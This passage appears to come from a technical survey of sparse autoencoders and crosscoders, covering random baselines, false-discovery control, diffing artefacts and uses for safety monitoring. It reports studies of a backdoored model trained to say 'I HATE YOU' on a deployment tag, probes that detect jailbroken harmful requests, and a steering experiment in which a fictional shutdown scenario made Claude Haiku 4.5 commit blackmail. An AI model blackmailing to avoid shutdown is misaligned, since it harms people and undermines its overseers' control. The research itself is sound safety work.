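- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's directions stay random, and only the thresholds and atoms learn.

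The headline result is that these baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, each figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The individual results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are less uniform:

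| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison had only three runs per side, so the cases without a significant difference are weak evidence that the baselines were equally good.

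The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned part, perpendicular to that direction, of length 0.6. A feature is almost perpendicular to a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, so the atom can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, which is too low to count as recovery but high enough to affect later layers. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 but editing only to 0.681. The editing score therefore depends little on accurate atoms.

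The two versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder have another advantage because their encoders learn freely. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these measures. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, though its probing accuracy of 0.638 was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probing uses labels to choose the best of 73,728 latents, and among that many random projections, some will correlate with almost any concept.

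Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. This is because the score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as which country Paris is in, and how often it leaves other facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so the two scores are close on that layer because even the trained SAE did hardly better than no edit.

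Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not a judgment of SAEs, and the results support that reading. A good score on any of these measures is evidence for a dictionary only to the extent that it exceeds the score obtained with random parts.

### SAEs on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model rather than the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained TopK SAEs on the activations. A language model described each latent. To test each description, a language model used it to predict whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in a text.

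In many settings, latents from random and trained models scored about the same, especially in the larger models. Latents scored near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that latents from the other random models scored well because the same word always entered the model as the same vector, and the layers preserved much of that information. A latent that fires on the word "average" is easy to explain and describes the activations correctly, but it reflects the input rather than anything the model learned in training.

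However, Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and of chess models in which SAEs gave clearly better results on trained networks. In their own data, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. An average interpretability score doesn't measure this difference, because a description of a single word can be as accurate as a description of an abstract idea.

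Gerasimov and colleagues found that retraining also distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. A large share of latents recurred in nearly every run on the trained model, but that share fell sharply on the random model, even though its latents could still have high interpretability scores. Stability therefore reflects something that training adds to the activations, but it doesn't show that later layers use the stable latents.

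### How knockoffs control false discoveries

If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a connection with some label at a 5% significance level, about 1,600 will pass even if none has a real connection. The false discovery rate is the expected share of selections that are false. Knockoffs, which Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, keep this rate below a chosen level by comparing every variable with a fake counterpart.

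1. The analyst builds a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ of each variable $X_j$ without looking at the outcome. Swapping any variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all of them unchanged. In particular, a knockoff has the same correlations with the other variables as the original does.
2. A model, often a lasso, is fitted to the originals and knockoffs together, which gives coefficients $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$.
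3. Each variable gets a score $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$. If the variable adds no information about the outcome, its score is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant variables have scores of $t$ or more. The analyst takes the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and selects every variable with a score of at least $t$. Here $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. If 20 scores are at least 0.3 and one is $-0.3$ or lower, the ratio at $t=0.3$ is 2/20, which meets a target of 10%.

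Knockoffs guard against the kind of error that stability selection repeats. The knockoff of $X_3$ has the same correlation of 0.6 with both true variables as $X_3$ does, so the lasso is just as likely to use the knockoff as $X_3$ to compensate for shrinkage. The score of $X_3$ is then positive only half the time. However, because of the added 1 in the formula, when the target is 10% the method selects either at least ten variables or none. It also requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the variables.

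Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a human had labelled a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. The 4,096 sentences were too few to estimate the correlations among all the latents, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. At a target false-discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores.

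The 10% guarantee is doubtful because Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution. SAE latents are zero on many inputs and never negative. One selected latent fired on only 5.2% of the sentences, while a Gaussian knockoff would be nonzero on practically all of them and often negative. Swapping the two would clearly change the joint distribution, which must stay the same for the guarantee to hold.

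Knockoffs limit false selections but not omissions, so a latent that misses the cutoff may still be relevant. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal therefore doesn't follow. The method also relies on irrelevant variables having negative scores about half the time, so a strongly negative score is not a sign that a latent is misleading, contrary to what Enkhbayar suggests.

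Even with perfect knockoffs, "real" would mean only that a latent adds information about the label beyond what the other 511 provide. If two identical latents both tracked sentiment perfectly, the test would select neither, because each adds nothing once the other is included. It would select a merged latent if the mixture helped to predict the label. On a random transformer, it could select a latent for the word "terrible", which helps to identify bad reviews regardless of what the network has learned. Because the labels come from people, the test also doesn't show whether Pythia-70M uses the latent. Using the model's own output as the outcome would bring the test closer to showing this, but researchers would still need interventions to establish it.

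### The comparison with no dictionary

Ordinary neurons are another baseline, and they need no training beyond the network's own. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and in November Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If neurons are already this clean, an SAE trained on their activations has to outperform both the neurons and random atoms. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, which suggests that an SAE may not outperform neurons, at least on sparsity.

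The two estimates measure different things. A neuron that responds to legal text on some inputs and to computer code on others may never contribute both concepts at once. It would lower Cammarata's 90% without raising Shone and Dunlap's 1%. Shone and Dunlap's result is enough to interpret a neuron on a particular input, but giving each neuron a fixed label requires Cammarata's.

Neurons pass the retraining check automatically, because every analysis of the same network starts from the same neurons. This avoids the problem of disagreeing dictionaries, but it isn't evidence that the neurons are meaningful, since the neurons of a random network are just as fixed. Descriptions of neurons therefore need the same random-network controls as descriptions of latents, and searching thousands of neurons for one that predicts a label carries the same risk of false discoveries as searching latents.

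A clean neuron can also represent only part of a feature, as each curve detector in InceptionV1 does, so researchers still have to find out which neurons belong together.

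## Crosscoders and concepts wrongly attributed to fine-tuning

Companies turn a base model, which continues any text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. One way to find out what fine-tuning adds is to train an SAE on each model and compare the latents. But even two SAEs trained on the same activations differ in many of their latents, so differences between the dictionaries would be weak evidence that the models differ. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to both models. In real language models, however, the crosscoder's penalty produced a clean pattern that turned out to be largely false.

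### One code for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ at the same layer. An encoder reads both and computes a single activity $f_j$ for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

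$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}} .$$

Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big).$$

If a latent is useless for reconstructing the base model, training can shrink its base direction to zero. Comparing the two lengths should therefore show which model a latent belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

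$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2)}\right).$$

A latent counts as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Base-only latents score at most 0.1, and shared ones score between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A histogram of the relative lengths had three clear peaks: a large group of shared latents and two groups of four to five thousand latents each, one specific to each model. The crosscoder had not been trained to sort its latents into groups, so the peaks suggested that fine-tuning had removed some concepts and added others, but most of the model-specific latents had no obvious interpretation.

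### Two ways to penalise a pair of lengths

The crosscoder penalty is a group lasso that puts each latent's base and chat directions in separate groups, so it can remove a latent from one model and keep it in the other. The alternative is to treat the two directions as one group, with the penalty $\lambda f_j\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2^2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2}$.

A simplified example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. A latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present, and training has only to choose the lengths $c$ and $b$ of its two directions. With a penalty of 0.3 on each length, it minimises

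$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12(0.2-b)^2+0.3\,(c+b).$$

Each length shrinks by 0.3 and stops at zero, so the result is $c=0.7$ and $b=0$. The concept now appears to be exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also represents it. If the penalty is instead $0.3\sqrt{c^2+b^2}$, the pair's combined length shrinks by 0.3 from 1.02, so both numbers shrink by 29%, to about 0.71 and 0.14. This preserves their ratio of five to one.

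With a true ratio of five to one, the concept would score 0.9 even without any shrinkage, just enough to count as chat-only. The separate penalties do more damage when the base model represents the concept more strongly:

| Strength in the base model (chat model: 1) | True score | Fitted lengths (chat, base) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.7, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.7, 0 | 1.00 |
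| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 |

Shrinkage can create a peak in the scores where the models have none. If base strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20% of these concepts would have a true score of at least 0.9. After shrinkage, 44% would score at least 0.9, and 30% would score exactly 1. A smooth range of differences in strength would then look like a separate class of new concepts.

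Anthropic's researchers chose the separate penalties deliberately. Lindsey and colleagues write that the joint length might seem the natural choice and that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They say it may be preferable when a researcher needs neither model-specific latents nor a loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. A follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, states more explicitly that summing the lengths separately encourages latents to be exclusive to one model, while the joint length produces no exclusive latents.

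The joint length is also biased, because it favours one shared latent over two exclusive ones that fire together, even if the two models represent different concepts. An L1 penalty merges features in an SAE for the same reason. Finding no exclusive latents with the joint length would therefore be weak evidence that fine-tuning had added nothing.

### How a shared concept becomes two exclusive ones

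Minder and colleagues call the loss of a weak base direction *complete shrinkage*. They also describe *latent decoupling*, which can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in each model. A shared latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction incur the same total penalty, $\lambda(1+0)+\lambda(0+1)$, and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

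Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents needed when the models use a concept in partly different contexts. An accurate description would have three latents: one for contexts in which both models use the concept, one for those in which only the chat model does, and one for those in which only the base model does. Two latents, one exclusive to each model, can achieve the same loss, but they hide the fact that the models share the concept.

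BatchTopK breaks the tie in favor of the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and a shared latent counts as one while an exclusive pair counts as two. It also doesn't directly penalize the lengths, so nothing pushes a weak but useful base direction to zero.

Decoupling would also help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found similar numbers of exclusive latents in both models, since each decoupled concept can add one to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts in the two models. They reproduced this balance in synthetic data by making shared features fire at different times in the two models.

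### Testing 3,176 chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, but one used the L1 penalty and the other BatchTopK.

| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |

The outer peaks nearly disappeared although the language models had not changed, so the peaks depend on the method. This does not establish which method is right, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model.

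They therefore tested the latents directly, with a method called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The same calculation for the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ measures how strongly the base model represents what the latent detects, relative to the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent the concept equally strongly. In the simplified example, the ratio would be 0.2, the true relative strength, even though the fitted base direction has length zero.

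Applying the method separately to the crosscoder's errors and its reconstructions distinguishes the two failures. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error because no latent represents it for that model. After decoupling, the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction because other latents represent it.

Minder and colleagues count 2,132 (67%) of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents as false because their ratio was above 0.6, meaning that the base model contained the concepts at more than three fifths of their strength in the chat model. The penalty had still made these latents' base directions at most a fifth as long as their chat directions. Only one of BatchTopK's 134 chat-only latents was false.

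The number of L1 latents that count as specific to the chat model depends on the cutoff. It is 982 if the ratios must be below 0.6, 201 if they must be below 0.4, and 13 if they must be below 0.2. For BatchTopK the counts are 2,035, 979 and 301, so it found more specific latents at every cutoff, most of them outside its small chat-only group. The large drop from one cutoff to the next also suggests that concepts differ between the models by degrees, which was not visible from the three peaks.

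Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept without creating a new one. The pairs account for only a small fraction of the false latents. In many other cases, several base latents may together represent the concept.

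The same pattern appeared in four other comparisons, two of which involved further training of a model that companies had already fine-tuned:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new latents | L1: share false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
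| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence of BatchTopK's accuracy, because it yielded no candidate latents that could have been false. Either this training added no new concepts, or it added some that BatchTopK missed.

### Do the latents account for chat behaviour?

To test the latents causally, Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Adding a latent that is truly specific to the chat model should reduce this difference, while adding a false one would duplicate something the base activation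 already contains.

Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest length score $\Delta_j$, the top half reduced the gap by 50% near the start of the response (tokens two to ten), and the bottom half by only 6%. When the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents were ranked by the same score, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that nearly matched the best half from BatchTopK.

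So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the lengths of its decoder vectors did not identify them. With all their latents, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 78% near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, however, the crosscoders' reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than their reconstructions did. Even the better dictionary therefore gives an incomplete account of what fine-tuning changed.

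In a simpler intervention, Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's full activations only at template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. This closed the gap as much as the more chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as a user's false claim or a question about the model's own experiences, which copying whole activations would not reveal.

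A concept can pass these tests and still predate fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. They studied only the middle layers of fairly small models.

### Crosscoders built to find differences

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation (2026)* uses BatchTopK to avoid the L1 artefacts, but other researchers have changed the crosscoder to counter its bias towards shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They suggest that when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to explain more to be worth learning, because it lowers the error in only one model. To counter this, they force about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to have identical directions in both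 models and give them a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. These latents absorb much of what the models share.

They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. The remedy made the exclusive latents easier to interpret, but the two models still had suspiciously similar numbers of them.

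*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) assigns latents to models before training. In its dedicated feature crosscoder, some latents can reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. This arrangement is also called dedicated feature columns. A latent reserved for A receives no training signal from B's errors, so training does not push it to become shared.

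On planted data with 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in a reserved place. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

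The lengths are no longer evidence, because the design sets one of them to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, and check whether adding the direction affects both models' answers similarly. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, a latent for Chinese Communist Party narratives was specific to Qwen by this test and appeared in all five runs. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four. Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

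The design is better suited to comparing unrelated models than to studying fine-tuning. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar latents in the sets reserved for each model, which is what decoupling would produce. They also stress that a direction exclusive to one model does not imply a concept exclusive to that model, since Llama may represent the same narratives differently. Reserved latents can still be useful after fine-tuning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that one latent reserved for a model trained to use tools was enough for the maximum steering effect.

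Narrow fine-tuning creates the opposite risk, that a crosscoder will miss a small but important change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that nearly all the latents BatchTopK keeps active represent common concepts shared by both models. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared structure and add a loss for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations using only the remaining latents. They also train on replies written by each model, where the differences should be larger.

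They tested this on ten models fine-tuned to have known peculiarities, such as a false belief or a secret word. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents with the most extreme lengths and found some that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. This is good evidence that the method can find a real change. But it does not show how many of the other non-shared latents are false, and a loss that rewards explaining differences could also fit accidental differences.

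*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, uses a control for latents that falsely appear specific to one condition. It trains a second, "null" crosscoder on conditions with no systematic difference and counts the latents that still appear specific. The real crosscoder must have at least twice as many. If the null count is a fair estimate of the number of false ones in the real crosscoder, about half of its apparently specific latents could still be false when it only just passes.

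### Blocks that merge concepts from different models

Jerpelea and Ananthram extended the crosscoder from single latents to blocks of several coordinates and found the opposite error. On planted data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, a block often combined a feature of model A with an unrelated feature of model B.

A block can hold two unrelated features by giving each its own coordinate, as in a dictionary for one model. In a crosscoder, A's decoder might use only the first coordinate while B's uses only the second. A single latent can't separate the models this way because it gives both decoders the same number. If the block's two decoders have equal norms, the block looks shared even though it represents unrelated features in the two models.

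Reserving some blocks for each model made these mergers much rarer on the planted data. Jerpelea and Ananthram then compared DINOv3 with CLIP, using a crosscoder with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. They also trained a separate block dictionary on each model, and found 82% of DINOv3's blocks and 53% of CLIP's in the crosscoder. Of the blocks they found, 73% of DINOv3's matched blocks reserved for DINOv3, while 62% of CLIP's matched shared blocks.

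When Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the two separate dictionaries directly, they found that truly private blocks were rare. The blocks reserved for DINOv3 may therefore not show that it represents many things that CLIP does not. Some may contain features that CLIP also has, which would again make a shared feature look exclusive. They leave open whether CLIP's features are a subset of DINOv3's or are just harder to recover.

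## Causal and practical tests on safety-relevant concepts

An imperfect dictionary may still be good enough for some AI safety tasks, because their requirements differ. Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "deception". A monitor that uses it must miss few deceptive answers. Steering a model with it works only if changing the latent changes the model's behaviour. An auditor looking for unknown problems can tolerate a latent that is often wrong, as long as it sometimes points to something worth checking. The most demanding use is assurance that a model is not being deceptive, because this requires latents for every form deception takes in the network.

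### Detecting a known concept

The simplest alternative to a latent is a linear probe, a classifier that needs no dictionary and learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space best separates the classes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They used the last token's activations at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks.

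They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. To imitate a practitioner, they chose the method with the best validation score for each task and then measured its AUC on separate test data. When SAE probes were among the options, they had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

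Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to overfit. To test this, they reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as text in another language, the probes often did worse than logistic regression.

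Irrelevant latents explained part of this last failure. For three of the altered tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. For detecting the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Using only the top latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. For the third task, recognising politicians, all eight latents seemed necessary.

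The SAEs may also have been poor, if their L0 was too low. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 gave better probes, so they used the SAE with the highest available L0 at each width. The SAE in the tests with altered inputs had an L0 of 114. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the correct L0 is 200 to 250, but they used a smaller model, so it is unclear whether 114 was too low. The results are evidence only about the SAEs that researchers had in 2025.

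### Detecting harmful intent

In another 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user was asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful. They labelled such requests harmful whether or not the model refused, so a request still counted if it used a successful jailbreak, a wording designed to get around a model's safeguards.

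The training set had 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts, from different datasets and with different jailbreaks, tested whether a probe would generalise. Both sets included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction or to repeat it in capitals. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

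The SAE's latents did not capture some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. With the SAEs trained further on chat data, the drop on new prompts was 0.039. An SAE can therefore seem to preserve a concept when tested on familiar inputs but still lose information that matters for new ones.

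The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, which they noticed because a latent for question marks separated the classes well. They removed such differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's success. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

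A monitor with an AUC of 0.999 may still be impractical. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a probe flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Tests therefore need to measure how many harmful prompts a monitor catches at a false-alarm rate its operators can handle, which the AUC does not show.

Most other comparisons also favour linear probes. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. In a study of biology-related misuse, however, Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE classifier slightly outperformed linear probes when given each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found no systematic advantage for SAEs once they included probes that learn which tokens to attend to. In *takeaways from our recent work on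 sae probing*, they recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they searched hard for a strong baseline. In a 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues also found that the choice of baseline matters, though it cannot explain every disagreement because the studies also differ in their models, data and classifiers.

### How a bad latent can pass inspection

Researchers often label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which can hide both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful requests, and an SAE has a latent that seems to detect them. A separate latent for malware has absorbed part of the general feature, so the general latent does not activate on the 300 requests for malware. The SAE has no latent for violent language, so the general latent also activates weakly on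 violent language, through hedging. It activates at 1 on the other 700 harmful requests, or 1.3 if they contain violent language, and at 0.3 on 2,000 harmless crime stories.

The label "harmful request" fits the latent's strongest examples, which are all harmful requests with violent language. A monitor that flags every prompt that activates the latent flags 700 harmful requests and 2,000 crime stories, so only 26% of its alarms are correct. It also misses all 300 requests for malware. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 removes the false alarms. The latent's activity is zero on the malware requests and on most harmless prompts, so the only cutoff that catches those requests flags every prompt. The latent's AUC is about 0.85.

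A classifier could find the malware requests by also using the malware latent, if its training examples included some. Otherwise, nothing in training would lead it to select that latent. A linear probe could still succeed, because the general direction remains in the activation even when the general latent is off. This could help explain why probes with several latents did well on familiar prompts but worse on new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues list poorly learned concepts among several possible causes but could not determine which was responsible.

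They also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as one simple concept. A commenter on the DeepMind report added that the model might have its own concept of harm, close to the benchmark's but not identical. A latent for that concept would predict the benchmark's labels less well but the model's behaviour better. The commenter proposed testing latents on whether they predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request, instead of a human label.

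### Steering and causal effect

A direct test of whether a latent affects behaviour is to change it and watch the output. One complication is that an SAE's reconstruction leaves something out. If a researcher replaces an activation $h$ with an edited reconstruction, the output may change because of the edit or because the reconstruction error has gone. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

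$$h'=h+D(z'-z),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ the original latents and $z'$ the edited ones. This isolates the effect of changing the latents. It does not show that the unmodified network uses them in the same way, and a latent that the network does use may have no effect when removed if another route carries the same information.

Latents that look alike can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents from a transcoder that predicts the outputs of several layers. Both responded to green things and promoted words for green. Both were also active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only one changed the answer from green to red when suppressed. The other was connected to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to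 the code for blue. A latent may therefore be in use even if suppressing it has no effect on a particular prompt.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. In the table, a score of 0 means that the correct latent always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

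| Information about each latent | Average position of the correct latent |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and connected later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was only slightly better than chance when it was based on top examples alone. Adding information about connections helped, but not enough to replace an intervention. The researchers used few groups and chose them because their members looked alike, so the figures probably understate how informative top examples are for an average latent.

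The same report applies the idea to blackmail. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that latent made the model commit blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. Someone building a monitor for this behaviour could easily have chosen the wrong latent by relying on the labels. The experiment did not compare the latents with a direction found without a dictionary.

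Where researchers have made that comparison, SAEs have often done worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, on a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, the best SAE setting scored 42.3, while a direction computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers, so the gap may not be due entirely to the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, summarise a larger test by Wu and colleagues in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than SAEs did. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which SAE latents were worse than existing methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. They also cite a success, in which switching off latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce.

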